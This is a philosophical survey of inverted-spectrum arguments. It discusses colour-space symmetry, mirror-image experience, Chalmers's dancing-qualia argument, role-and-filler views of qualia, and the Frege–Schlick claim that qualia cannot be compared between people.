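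Justin Broackes objects that even black and white cannot be swapped. According to his abstract in *The Inverted Spectrum*, they are connected differently to illumination, shadow and visibility. When the lamps go out, for example, a room gets blacker until nobody can see anything in it. Since vivid yellow is light and vivid blue is dark, he infers that yellow and blue could not be reversed unless light and dark could be. The objection is strong if the two agents must share all their dispositions in changing light. It is weaker against someone who thinks the connection between blackness and fading light is a fact about what causes an experience and not about how it feels.

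David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon make a much more general claim, that "every possible quality space must be asymmetrical". A quality space is the arrangement of all the qualities that a sense can present. In *Color and the Inverted Spectrum* (2000), they conclude that any possible version of the inverted spectrum argument is unsound. They hold that an experience's role fixes which colour it represents, and that what it represents fixes how it feels. Symmetry would be awkward for this theory because, if a space had a non-trivial automorphism, two different qualities could occupy matching positions in it, and relations among the qualities would not be enough to say which was which. But that difficulty is not by itself a reason to think that there are no symmetrical quality spaces.

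Liu (2024), in *Hole Argument and Inverted Qualia*, considers the claim too strong and offers two counterexamples. The first is left and right, and the second is the mantis shrimp *Gonodactylus smithii*, whose eyes detect every way light can be polarised. The possible polarisations form a solid ball, which looks the same after a reflection, so we can ask whether one shrimp's experience of horizontally polarised light is like another's experience of vertically polarised light. This shows that the physical range the shrimp detects is symmetrical, but its quality space might not be. If horizontal polarisation meant something to the shrimp that vertical polarisation did not, it could tell them apart by their significance, as people can tell yellow from blue by its lightness.

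Liu also describes an agent with a symmetrical colour space. It could say that two patches shown together were different, but if it saw one of them alone a moment later, it could not say which one it was, even if the two had looked as different as red and green look to us. Liu compares this to a child who knows that the two hands differ but not which is the right one. Liu suspects that some people learn to tell their hands apart only from an asymmetrical mark, such as a burn on one hand.

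### Left and right

Left and right allow a cleaner inversion than colours do, because neither side has a distinguishing feature like the lightness of yellow. Lee, in *The Experience of Left and Right*, imagines a man who sorts things, tells them apart and finds his way about exactly as you do, but whose experiences are the mirror image of yours. When he walks through an apartment, his experience is like yours when you walk the mirrored route through a mirror-image copy of it. All his senses are inverted in this way, so turning clockwise feels to him the way turning anticlockwise feels to you, and a ball hitting his left elbow feels the way it would if it hit your right.

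Lee's argument that such a man is possible starts from relationism, the view that a left glove and a right glove differ only in that they do not match each other. Let Lefty be a normal person with his eyes shut, and Righty a mirror-image copy of him.

1. If the apartment and everything else around Lefty were a mirror image of what they are, he would have a mirrored experience on opening his eyes. A sign reading "MIT" would read "TIM".
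2. If relationism is true, Lefty in the mirrored world and Righty in the actual world are the same physical situation, because each person stands in the same relations to his surroundings.
3. Experiences supervene on the physical layout of the whole universe.
4. So Righty, looking at the actual apartment, has an experience that is the mirror image of Lefty's.

Absolutists, who think a glove's handedness is an intrinsic property, can reject the second step. They can say that reflecting the person as well as the surroundings reverses the experience again, so Lefty and Righty have the same experience of the same room. The argument therefore depends on whether handedness is intrinsic, which is a question about space rather than minds.

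Even if the mirror-image argument succeeds, it does not show that physical duplicates can differ in experience. Lefty and Righty start as mirror images, and once they look at the same room, their brains are in different physical states. Lee replies that inversion arguments usually require two people to be alike only in everyday abilities such as sorting and navigating. Righty would find writing strange at first, but he could learn to read it, and Lee doubts that learning to do so would reverse his experience.

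Lee then considers a perfectly symmetrical person, Simon. A mirror copy of Simon is simply another Simon, so the argument implies that he has the same experience of a room as of its mirror image. He couldn't say which side of him a lamp was on, or whether a word read "TIM" or "MIT". Yet he could walk to the lamp whichever side it was on, and if he saw "MIT" followed by "TIM", he could say that the second word differed from the first. Lee considers this last ability fairly forceful evidence against the relationist's account, because it is odd to say that Simon can notice the difference between two experiences that each lack a definite orientation. The case matters for colour because it shows that a symmetrical agent can detect differences but cannot name the things that differ unless it has something asymmetrical to compare them with.

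### What inverted twins could do in imagination

A model with three interchangeable colour channels is enough to state this limit exactly. Write a colour as a triple (r, g, b) giving the amounts of red, green and blue. There are six ways to permute the channels: leave them unchanged, swap one of the three pairs, or rotate all three in either direction. Applying one permutation after another always gives one of the six, and each can be undone, so they form a mathematical group. Human colour is not this symmetrical, but the model is the most favourable case for inversion.

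In this thought experiment, a woman has a physically identical twin whose red and blue qualia are exchanged. Each triple (r, g, b) stands for a quale, not for anything a scientist could learn by examining their brains. The exchange is e(r, g, b) = (b, g, r). When both look at blood, the woman has (1, 0, 0) and her twin has (0, 0, 1).

Both can also alter colours in imagination. If f is such an operation and the twins are to remain inverted counterparts, then applying f and exchanging the channels must give the same result in either order:

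f(e(x)) = e(f(x)) for every colour x.

An operation that satisfies this condition is equivariant with respect to e. Imagining a scene in shades of grey is equivariant, because replacing each channel by the average of all three gives the same result whichever two have changed places. Rotating red to green, green to blue and blue to red is not. Call this rotation ρ, so that ρ(r, g, b) = (b, r, g). Starting from pure red, the two orders give different answers:

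- ρ(e(1, 0, 0)) = ρ(0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0), which is red
- e(ρ(1, 0, 0)) = e(0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 0), which is green

Suppose now that someone tells both women to rotate red to green to blue. They learned these words from blood, grass and the sea, so each gives blood the look that grass has for her, and so on. The twin has to translate through her own exchanged channels. Her operation is e, then ρ, then e again:

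e(ρ(e(r, g, b))) = e(ρ(b, g, r)) = e(r, b, g) = (g, b, r)

This is the opposite rotation, which sends red to blue, blue to green and green to red. Nobody notices, because the two women give the same reports:

| Both look at | Original: before and after | Twin: before and after | Both say it now looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | (1, 0, 0) → (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) → (0, 1, 0) | grass |
| Grass | (0, 1, 0) → (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) → (1, 0, 0) | the sea |
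| The sea | (0, 0, 1) → (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) → (0, 0, 1) | blood |

If the twin also performed the rotation ρ on her qualia, she would say that blood now looked like the sea, while the original would say that it looked like grass. Physically identical women in identical surroundings cannot say different things, so they cannot both perform ρ.

If any of the six permutations could relate one twin to another, an operation open to all of them must be equivariant with respect to all six. We can count the possibilities by sorting states according to how many different states result from permuting their channels. A grey gives only itself. A colour in which one channel stands out, such as pure red, belongs to a set of three. A colour with three different amounts belongs to a set of six. A set of two arises for a state that records only the direction in which the channels run, like the direction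 of a clock. The table gives the number of equivariant operations from a set of one size to a set of another:

| From a set of | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The zeros arise because any permutation that leaves x unchanged must also leave f(x) unchanged. Exchanging green and blue leaves pure red unchanged, so it must also leave unchanged whatever f turns pure red into. Pure red can therefore become pink, grey or its complement, which all have equal amounts of green and blue, but it cannot become green. In the bottom row, all three amounts differ, so an agent can exchange the largest and smallest, or pick out the middle one. Equivariant operations can therefore use the order of the amounts within a colour, but not the identity of a channel.

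Words have no colour channels, so permuting the channels does not change a word. An equivariant route from a colour to a word must therefore give the same word for pure red, pure green and pure blue. The twins can say "red" only because they have something to compare the colour with, such as a memory of blood. The present colour matches the remembered one for both twins or for neither. Simon is in the same position when he can distinguish a second word from the first but cannot tell which word he saw.

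Joining the brains of the twins, who are physical duplicates, would not reveal a difference in their qualia, because both brains would supply exactly the same signals and the joined system would register a match. Robots A and B from the double swap have different codes, so a cable that sent B's code for a tomato into A's register would make A say "green", although a functionalist would deny that this revealed a difference in qualia. A person who imagines a red patch beside a blue one, and supposes that they show how blood looks to her and to her twin, is comparing the patches within one mind. No mind, and no machine built from the two brains, could make that comparison between the twins. This gives some reason to suspect that the supposed difference comes from imagining a point of view that nobody could occupy.

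Realists about qualia can accept all of this and still say that the twins differ. They argue that physics describes how things are related, and that something must stand in those relations. One quality may play the part of red in one world and a different quality may play it in a physically identical world, just as pieces of different shapes can serve as rooks in the same game of chess. On this view, the original woman knows which quality plays the part for her from having the experience, not from any test. The calculation does not refute this, but it does show that whatever she says or does because of that knowledge, her twin says and does too.

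### Moving the relations along with the colours

So far the relations have stayed fixed while the colours moved, so an asymmetry could reveal a swap. If we change the relations to match the swap, asymmetries no longer reveal it. In the example with red, orange and yellow, we can exchange red and orange and then redefine d so that red, now in the middle, is at distance 1 from both the others. The new structure has exactly the same form as the old one. This works for any one-to-one rearrangement of any structure, however asymmetric.

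The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman's paper *The scrambling theorem* (2006) claims to prove that spectrum inversions, and one-to-one scramblings of colours in general, are logically possible. It says the symmetries of colour space are irrelevant to the proof, and concludes that conscious experiences are not identical with functional relations. Byrne and Hilbert published a critique of the proof. One reason to doubt it is that a scrambling requires experiences to stay the same while their relations change. If being between red and yellow is part of what makes an experience the quale of orange, then an experience moved elsewhere is no longer that quale. A functionalist will say that Hoffman's argument assumes its conclusion by treating experiences as separable from their relations, and that no theorem about rearrangements can establish that assumption.

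Liu draws the opposite conclusion from a parallel case in physics. The equations of general relativity still hold if one smoothly shifts all the matter and geometry in a region across the points of spacetime. So if a galaxy passes through a point E in one solution, there is another solution in which no galaxy does, and no observation could distinguish the two. This is the hole argument, from which Einstein wrongly concluded in 1913 that such equations would leave the future undetermined. The standard answer is that both solutions describe the same situation, because a point has no identity apart from the matter and geometry located there. Liu thinks that qualia likewise have no identity apart from their place in the geometry of colour, so the inverted twin would be the same as the original under a different description.

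Liu admits that this interpretation doesn't strictly follow even in physics, but thinks it is hard to resist. It is easier to resist for colours, because many people claim to be aware of how red looks, whereas nobody claims to be aware of a bare point of spacetime. Liu replies that people are more aware of differences between colours than of the colours themselves. An observer with good vision can barely distinguish lights of 550 and 554 nanometres side by side, but once they are off she remembers both as roughly green. In experiments from the 1950s, people could distinguish about 150 pure spectral colours but could identify only about 15 on their own. These results are evidence against the idea that every shade has a quale its owner can recognise again. The evidence is weaker for red and green, which people identify easily, and people may fail to recognise a shade later because they misremember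 it.

Hoffman and Liu both rely on automorphisms, which are rearrangements that leave the pattern of relations intact, and each needs a further premise to draw a conclusion about qualia. Hoffman assumes that experiences are something more than the pattern, while Liu assumes that they are not. An automorphism can show that a swap would go unnoticed if qualia existed separately from the pattern, but it cannot show that they do.

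## The argument that the same organisation brings the same experience

David Chalmers thinks that experiences are more than a pattern of relations, yet he expects agents with the same pattern to have the same experiences. He thinks that functional duplicates with inverted qualia are logically possible, because the idea seems to contain no contradiction, but he argues that the laws of nature rule them out.

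The principle of organisational invariance, as Chalmers (1995) states it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, is that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences with exactly the same qualia. A description of functional organisation lists the components, the number of states each can be in, and the rules by which earlier states and inputs produce later states and outputs. It does not specify what the components and states are in themselves, so a silicon chip can replace a neuron. The grain is fine enough if the description determines everything the system is disposed to do. The systems must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping duplicate does not share the experiences of someone who is awake.

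### Fading qualia and dancing qualia

Chalmers has a separate argument against duplicates with no experience at all. If a man's neurons were replaced one at a time with chips that do the same work, and the silicon duplicate at the end experienced nothing, his experience must either have vanished abruptly when a single neuron was replaced or have faded along the way. If it faded, a man halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, could watch a basketball game and say that the uniforms are bright red while experiencing only a tepid pink. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a rational, conscious being could be so wrong about everything he experiences.

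This does not rule out inversion. If the silicon duplicate has the quale of blue where the man has the quale of red, those halfway along may simply have qualia in between. They make no mistake like Joe's, because their experiences can be as vivid and as varied as they say. Chalmers therefore uses a different argument, which he calls dancing qualia:

1. Suppose that a person and a silicon functional duplicate both look at an apple, and that the person has the quale of red and the duplicate the quale of blue.
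2. Replace the person's brain with equivalent silicon circuits, a tenth at a time. Every stage is a functional duplicate of every other.
3. At some pair of neighbouring stages, the qualia must differ by enough for one person who had both to notice the difference.
4. Go back to the earlier stage of that pair. Leave the neural circuit in place, install beside it the silicon circuit that would replace it, and add a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of the brain.
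5. Each flip of the switch changes the person's qualia, say from red to blue and back, while she looks at the apple.
6. The two circuits do the same work, so she goes on exactly as she would have done without the flip. She does not start or exclaim, and she forms no belief that anything has changed.

The third step depends on a simple calculation. Let E₀, E₁, …, E₁₀ be the experiences at the eleven stages, and let t be the largest difference that a person can fail to notice. If differences between experiences add up as distances do, then

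d(E₀, E₁₀) ≤ d(E₀, E₁) + d(E₁, E₂) + … + d(E₉, E₁₀).

If none of the ten steps were larger than t, red and blue would differ by at most 10t. Chalmers takes it as obvious that ten unnoticeable changes cannot turn red into blue, so at least one step must be larger than t. This holds whether the experiences change smoothly or in jumps.

Chalmers concludes that we should give up the supposition in the first step, because otherwise a rational person paying full attention could miss a striking change in her own experience. He admits that this is not a proof, because an opponent can accept that this could happen.

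### A law of nature

Chalmers compares inverted duplicates to a world without relativity. Such a world is intelligible, but that does not show that Einstein's theory is false in ours. He finds dancing qualia barely intelligible, like the idea that the world came into existence five minutes ago.

Chalmers gives a further reason why his argument cannot make inversion logically impossible. The argument starts from the empirical fact that some system with a certain organisation has experiences of a certain kind. Even if unnoticed dancing qualia were a contradiction, it would follow only that all systems with that organisation have the same kind of experience. There could still be another world in which they all had the quale of blue on seeing an apple. In *The Conscious Mind*, he adds that organisational invariance is probably not a fundamental law, since it would be odd for basic laws to mention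 anything as complex as the organisation of a brain. He expects it to follow from simpler laws that connect experience with physical processes.

Chalmers calls the resulting position nonreductive functionalism. On this view, an agent's organisation determines its qualia, but the qualia need not themselves be functional properties. Some physicalists and some dualists could accept this.

### Could a subject miss so large a change?

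The main published objection comes from van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), who distinguish a change of experience from an experience of change in *Let's Dance!* Suppose the switch connects either Bob's own visual cortex or a silicon copy, and call the two systems CarboBob and SiliBob. Even if CarboBob has the quale of red and SiliBob has the quale of blue, it does not follow that either experiences a change from red to blue.

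To notice the change, SiliBob would have to remember how the apple looked before the flip. But van Heuveln and colleagues hold that people remember a colour by reactivating some of the mechanisms they used to see it, and in SiliBob those mechanisms are now silicon. So his memory of the apple also has the quale of blue, and the apple looks just as he remembers it. He is like Dennett's coffee taster Chase, whose memory of a taste may have drifted along with the taste, except that SiliBob's memory changes in an instant.

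This explains why nobody would report a change, but Chalmers already accepts that nobody would. It does make the subject's mistake less serious. SiliBob is right that his present experience matches his present memory, and wrong only about what the apple looked like a second ago. That mistake is easier to believe than one about an experience he is having now.

A small change to the case means it no longer involves memory. The switch now controls only the circuits for the left half of Bob's visual field, and he looks at a wide red wall. After one flip he has the quale of blue on the left and the quale of red on the right at the same time, yet he sincerely judges that the wall is the same colour all over. Anyone who ties qualia to the material of the circuit has to accept this mistake as well. They can explain it, because whatever part of the brain compares the two sides receives the same signals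 as before. Schwitzgebel makes this kind of reply in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010). He sees nothing absurd in supposing that introspection would miss a real difference if what passes from the back of the brain to the front is exactly the same. A commenter on his post answered, correctly, that Chalmers does not claim that dancing qualia involve a contradiction, but Schwitzgebel's point is that they may not even be implausible.

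People do miss large changes in what they see. Chalmers mentions experiments in which Rensink, O'Regan and Clark changed significant features of a picture, usually after a short gap, and viewers who were not concentrating on those features did not notice. He allows that his argument does not cover qualia outside the centre of attention. But a view that relied on this exception would be strange, because an inverted quale at the edge of vision would presumably have to flip back whenever the person attended to it.

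Chalmers also imagines carrying out the experiment on himself. He predicts that he would report seeing the same red throughout, and thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But his report should not persuade anyone, because people who believe his qualia would change predict the same report.

### Whether the argument begs the question

Chalmers relies on the principle that a person can notice when her experience changes significantly. The evidence for this comes from ordinary life, where a change in experience comes with a change in functioning. For example, someone falling asleep has dimmer experiences and also reacts less. Nobody has reported an experience that changed while every function stayed the same, but such a report would itself be a change in function. Applying the principle to the switch extends it to the one kind of case that the opponent thinks is an exception.

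In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) reports a related complaint that Block raised in 2023 about Joe. Chalmers says that Joe has no functional pathology, because he functions as well as he did at the start. Block answers that the processes Joe uses for introspection are misfiring, and that defining "pathology" so that functional duplicates must be equally healthy begs the question. Mogensen agrees that the argument needs a firmer account of what introspection can reach, but he would not be surprised if someone found one, because something bizarre is clearly happening to Joe. Block's complaint applies equally to the person with the switch.

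Without relying on the word "pathology", Chalmers replies that the molecules in a brain change constantly while its neurons go on doing the same jobs. If qualia depend on how the brain carries out its functions, they may be "dancing" (changing back and forth) all the time, and our failure to notice would not be evidence against this. He sees no principled reason why a change from neurons to silicon should affect qualia when a change within neurons does not.

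Those who identify qualia with neural states can give such a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some recent defenders of the identity thesis point out that neuroscientists sort neural states into broader types than early identity theorists assumed. If a quale is a neural state of a broad type, it survives when a few molecules are replaced but may not survive when neurons are replaced with chips. On this view, our qualia stay steady in ordinary life, but the view does not explain why they should change at the boundary of that type rather than somewhere else.

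The dancing argument therefore has more force against opponents who believe both that qualia depend on physical make-up and that attentive people can always notice large changes in their qualia, because they have to give up one of these beliefs. Block can accept unnoticed dancing more easily, because he already holds that people can be wrong about their own qualia.

### Many small steps

Replacing neurons one at a time might change a person's qualia too little to notice each time. This does not answer the argument against inversion, because one switch can control many neurons. A switch for a tenth of the brain would make all the small changes in that tenth at once.

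The switch can control only a limited part of the brain. Chalmers says that if it replaced half the brain, one might reasonably think that it created a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. He thinks that 20 or 25 per cent would be safe. A mild inversion, such as an exchange of dark red for a slightly darker red, could then escape the argument if it were made up of four or five unnoticeable differences. But if colour experience depends on a small area of the visual cortex, one switch could replace the whole area, and even the mildest noticeable inversion would happen in a single flip.

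That last reply is questionable if experience does not depend on one small area. Mogensen considers the view that a conscious experience is a pattern of activity spread across the brain. As chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity. There may then be no fact, in the middle of the series, about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, though he definitely has no other. He therefore has no faded experiences to be wrong about.

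Mogensen offers this as an answer to the fading argument, but an opponent could adapt it to inversion. Suppose the early stages definitely have the quale of red, the late stages definitely have the quale of blue, and a long stretch in between has neither definitely. Then no switch small enough to leave someone the same person would take her from definite red to definite blue. The drawback is that for many stages there would be no fact about which colour the apple looked, even to a person staring at it.

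In 1995 Chalmers considered dancing qualia much harder to accept than fading qualia. Mogensen reports that Chalmers has since changed his mind and now regards the fading argument as stronger. That weakens Chalmers's case for shared qualia in particular, because the fading argument concerns whether functional duplicates have experiences, not which experiences they have.

### Qualia as what fills a role

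On the rival view, qualia belong to whatever carries out a function. In *A Role for Qualia* (2022), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport approaches this view through a puzzle about numbers. He starts from three claims that cannot all be true: the mental is functional, qualia are mental, and qualia are not functional.

Peano's axioms say how the natural numbers follow one another but not what they are. Many sequences of sets satisfy them. Writing ∅ for the empty set, the number 3 could be either of these:

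- {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}
- {{{∅}}}

The upper set has three members and the lower has one. The number 1, which is {∅} in both sequences, is a member of only the upper set. These differences don't affect arithmetic. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets, and that any object can play the role of 3.

Rapaport applies the same distinction between role and filler to qualia. The role of red is what a state does in an agent's mental life, and it is mental and functional. The filler is the physical state that plays that role, as Richard Burton once played Hamlet, and is not functional. One agent could fill the role of red with the state that another agent uses for green.

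To illustrate this, Rapaport uses two functions with the same rule and different starting values:

- f(0) = q and f(n + 1) = g(f(n))
- h(0) = r and h(n + 1) = g(h(n)), where r ≠ q

The shared rule g stands for the agents' organisation, and the starting values stand for their qualia. But the two functions will usually give different results. If g adds 1, q is 0 and r is 5, then f gives 0, 1, 2 and h gives 5, 6, 7, so the difference is detectable. An inversion is undetectable only if the swap carries through every later state and cancels out before the output, as in the double swap.

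A functionalist can also use the comparison with numbers. Two people who represent 3 by different sets are still thinking of the same number, so two agents with different fillers might still have the same quale. Rapaport resists this because he is sure he experiences something when he looks at a red light. He says he is content not to know what the number 3 is, but not content to say the same about qualia. He also grants that his distinction leaves open the hardest question, which is why a particular firing of neurons looks red instead of sounding like a bell.

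Shoemaker also tied qualia to what fills the role, but he rejected zombies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did so because if they were possible, none of us could know that our own experiences have any qualia. Chalmers raises a similar worry about inversion, arguing that if duplicates can be inverted, none of us can know that our qualia are staying the same. Block suggested that an experience might combine a functional state with a quale, and that the quale might be a physico-chemical state.

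### What each view predicts for the two robots

If robot B is an exact copy of robot A, both views predict that the two robots share their qualia, since they have the same organisation and fillers. Chalmers's argument does not rule out the view that an agent's history helps to fix its qualia, because no switch can change the past. He finds it unlikely, since the distant past would have to affect present qualia without leaving any trace in the agent's present structure.

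Suppose that B runs the same program with the same codes, but stores them magnetically, while A stores them as electric charge. Chalmers predicts that A and B have the same qualia. The view that qualia are fillers allows a difference but does not predict one, because it leaves open which physical differences matter. Rapaport describes a filler both as the value of a variable and as part of the physical implementation. When the two robots look at a tomato, the value is 17 in both, but the physical state is different.

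This disagreement would not matter if only neurons could do what neurons do. Some philosophers doubt that other materials could, partly because the brain's functioning may depend on hormones as well as electrical impulses. Mogensen notes that organisational invariance is a conditional claim, so it could be true even if no silicon duplicate of a brain is possible. The double swap avoids the difficulty because A and B can be made of the same materials.

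In that case Rapaport's view allows B's qualia to be inverted, but Chalmers's principle does not, because his definition of functional organisation leaves out what the states are in themselves.

Chalmers discusses a similar case in a human brain, in which surgeons exchange the inputs for red and blue to a central area and rewire everything downstream to compensate. This seems to change the person's qualia but not her behaviour. Chalmers replies that no simple rewiring could do this, since the area's outputs include memories and motor instructions. He adds that the rewiring would preserve only her behaviour, not her functional organisation. He imagines that she would notice the switch and feel as if a puppeteer were interfering with her actions. His first objection does not apply to the robots, because the engineer only has to exchange two numbers wherever they occur.

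Whether the robots have the same organisation depends on how finely we divide them into components. Suppose that each code occupies six memory cells, so that 17 is 010001 and 42 is 101010, and that both robots use 000000 for black. B's states correspond perfectly to A's if we count the whole register as one component, but not if we count each cell as a component. When both robots look at something black, every cell in both registers holds 0, so a 0 in A must correspond to a 0 in B. But when they look at a tomato, A has two cells holding 1 and B has three, so no pairing of the cells makes them match.

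Chalmers's principle requires only that organisation be described in enough detail to determine behaviour. A description at the level of the register is detailed enough, so his principle implies that A and B have the same qualia. A functionalist who thinks experience depends on organisation at the level of single cells could accept that B's qualia are inverted.

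## Whether experiences of different agents can be compared at all

Chalmers and his opponents disagree about whether robots A and B share their qualia, but both sides assume that there is a fact about whether they do. On the Frege–Schlick view there is no such fact. On this view, a person can meaningfully compare her own experiences with each other, as when she says that a tomato looks more like a strawberry than like a lime, but she can't meaningfully compare her qualia with someone else's. Shoemaker, who rejects the view, named it after the German logician Gottlob Frege and Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of logical positivists.

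On the Frege–Schlick view, the claim that two people's reds are inverted has no content, and neither does the claim that they are the same. Someone who rejects inversion on these grounds therefore cannot add that everybody's red is alike, or that it probably is because human brains are similar. The view also differs from scepticism, since Locke thought that nobody could find out whether two men's colours were inverted, whereas the Frege–Schlick view holds that there is no fact to find out.

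Even on the view that qualia cannot be compared between people, much of what people say about each other's colour experience makes sense and is often true, such as that tomatoes look red to most people. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a defender of this view must deny that Q_R, the quale common to one person's experiences of tomatoes and blood, is the property of being an experience of something that looks red. Otherwise two people to whom a tomato looks red would share a quale. Vision scientists can also record that two people pick different lights as pure green, but a defender of the view will not describe this as a difference in qualia.

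### Points, planes and the limits of communication

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Frege imagined two rational beings who can intuit only the properties and relations studied in projective geometry, such as several points lying on one line. What one intuits as a point, the other intuits as a plane, and vice versa. Frege argued that they would understand each other perfectly, agree on every theorem and never discover the difference.

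This works because of a symmetry called duality. In three-dimensional projective geometry, parallel planes meet at infinity, and every theorem remains true if "point" and "plane" change places:

- Any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two planes meet in exactly one line.
- Three points that are not on one line lie on exactly one plane, and three planes that do not share a line meet in exactly one point.

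Coordinates show why. Four numbers, not all zero, specify a point, and four numbers also specify a plane. (Multiplying all four by the same non-zero number makes no difference.) The point (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) lies on the plane [a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄] if and only if

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ = 0.

The equation treats the two sets of numbers in the same way. For example, the point (1, 1, 1, 1) lies on the plane [1, −1, 2, −2] because 1 − 1 + 2 − 2 = 0, and the point (1, −1, 2, −2) lies on the plane [1, 1, 1, 1] for the same reason. If the only relation is whether a point lies on a plane, swapping each point with the plane that has the same numbers is an automorphism, and there are none of the asymmetries that would reveal a swap of human colours.

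Frege concluded that "point" has the same objective meaning for both beings, provided that meaning excludes what each of them intuits. He treated colour words similarly, holding that "white" often refers to an objective quality of snow, not to a sensation, because we cannot know that our sensations agree with other people's. His 1884 claim was therefore about knowledge and communication. Describing his example even requires the kind of comparison that the Frege–Schlick view rules out, since one being intuits as a point what the other intuits as a plane.

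Frege went further in his essay *The Thought* (1918). He imagines a colour-blind companion who cannot tell a strawberry from its leaves by colour, and asks whether the companion sees the leaf as red, the berry as green, or both in some colour that Frege has never seen. He calls these questions nonsensical because the word "red", when it describes sense impressions, applies only within one consciousness. He adds that moving an impression from one mind to another would not help, because nobody could tell whether the impression that appeared in the second mind was the one that had disappeared from the first.

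In *Form and Content*, lectures he gave in London in 1932, Schlick argues that people can communicate only structure. A speaker might describe a leaf's green as yellower than an emerald and darker than a lime. This gives the colour's place among other colours, and the listener fits it to whatever qualities his own experiences have. If the speaker holds up a sample instead, the listener still experiences only his own quality. Whatever the speaker conveys would be equally true for a listener whose qualities were different. This is a good argument that words cannot convey a quale to someone who has never had it. To conclude that two people's qualia neither match nor differ, one must also assume that a difference nobody can communicate is not a difference.

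### With and without verification

The logical positivists held that the meaning of a factual statement lies only in how it could be tested. In *Positivism and Realism* (1932), Schlick applies this to experiences of colour. He says he can test whether two pieces of green paper look alike to him by looking at both. But if he asks whether a second observer experiences green as he does, he can check only that observer's words and behaviour, which would be the same either way. So saying that they have the same experience can mean only that their reactions correspond. Schlick considers the further claim that their experiences are alike in quality meaningless rather than false.

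Few philosophers still accept this theory of meaning. A statement about what lay at some spot on Earth a billion years ago may be untestable and still be true or false. The theory also doesn't justify the Frege–Schlick view's distinction between comparing experiences across people and comparing them within one life. The coffee taster Chase cannot test whether his coffee tastes as it did six years ago, since his memory may have changed along with the taste, so a strict verificationist should call that question meaningless too. The Frege–Schlick view therefore needs another reason for the distinction.

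Robert Stalnaker's *Comparing Qualia Across Persons* (1999) argues that different people's qualia cannot be compared. As Speaks explains in *Interpersonal comparisons of phenomenal character* (2009), Stalnaker takes talk about qualia to be about relations between a single subject's experiences, not about a property that each experience has by itself. The necessary relations do not hold between two people's experiences, so there is no hidden fact about whether their qualia are alike. Stalnaker uses analogies from economics and the theory of space to answer the objection that if two experiences each have a phenomenal character, those characters must be either alike or different.

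Economists assign utilities to represent a person's preferences among outcomes and gambles. Suppose Ann's utilities are 0 for tea, 1 for coffee and 3 for cocoa. Then she is indifferent between getting coffee for sure and a gamble with a one-third chance of cocoa and a two-thirds chance of tea. The numbers 10, 20 and 40 represent the same preferences. If u represents someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. The gap between coffee and cocoa is twice the gap between tea and coffee on every such scale, so comparing the two gaps is meaningful.

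Suppose Ben's utilities are 0, 2 and 3. If both get cocoa instead of coffee, Ann gains 2 and Ben gains 1. But if we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, which doesn't change his preferences, he gains 10. So if utility only represents preferences, it makes no sense to ask which of them gains more.

The analogy with space starts from a relational theory, on which a thing's place consists in its distances and directions from other things. If two universes had no spatial relations between them, it would make no sense to ask whether a star in one was in the same place as a star in the other.

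These analogies show that Stalnaker's position is coherent without verificationism, but not that qualia resemble utilities or places. Speaks describes an alternative close to common sense, on which a person clearly grasps how an experience seems to her at a given time, even if she finds it hard to put into words. She can therefore understand what it would take for someone else's experience to have the same quale. It would have to seem this way to that person. Whether it would also have the same physical basis is a separate question.

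Wittgenstein had criticised explanations of this form in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone might claim to know what "it is five o'clock on the sun" means, because it means that the time there is the same as it is here at five o'clock. This explanation does not work unless we already know what would make the two times the same. A defender of the Frege–Schlick view can raise the same objection to the claim that an experience seems "this way" to someone else. But we know why the time of day makes no sense on the sun, since it depends on where the sun stands in the sky. To show that comparing qualia between subjects makes no sense for a similar reason, Stalnaker needs a quale to be a position among a subject's experiences, which is also what Hoffman and Liu disagree about.

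The same disagreement affects Austen Clark's theory, which Ross discusses. Clark starts from the fact that people largely agree about which colours are more alike, even if the same light gives them different experiences. He holds that explaining these similarities by brain processes also explains how colours feel. Critics reply that this leaves out the individual feelings that are more or less alike. Stalnaker could answer that there are no individual feelings to compare between two people, but this is unlikely to satisfy the critics, since each believes he knows at least one such feeling in his own case.

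### A plug that fits either way

Dennett considers whether technology could settle the question by connecting two brains. In his thought experiment, known as the brainstorm machine after the film *Brainstorm* (1983), a device on Ann's head feeds her visual experience into Ben's brain. With his eyes closed, Ben accurately describes everything Ann is looking at, except that he reports a yellow sky and red grass. This seems to confirm that their qualia are inverted. Then a technician turns the device's plug through 180 degrees, and Ben reports a blue sky and green grass. The experiment gives no way to tell which orientation of the plug is correct, so it cannot establish whether their qualia are inverted.

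Ben's report depends both on how his qualia are related to Ann's and on what the cable does to them:

| | The cable preserves qualia | The cable inverts qualia |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben share qualia | "The sky is blue" | "The sky is yellow" |
| Their qualia are inverted | "The sky is yellow" | "The sky is blue" |

Ben could give either report whether he and Ann share qualia or have inverted qualia. The technician could tell which from his report only if she already knew whether the cable preserves qualia. She could adjust the cable until Ben's reports agreed with Ann's, but that would assume that the two share qualia. Dennett concludes that qualia cannot be compared between people, even with perfect technology.

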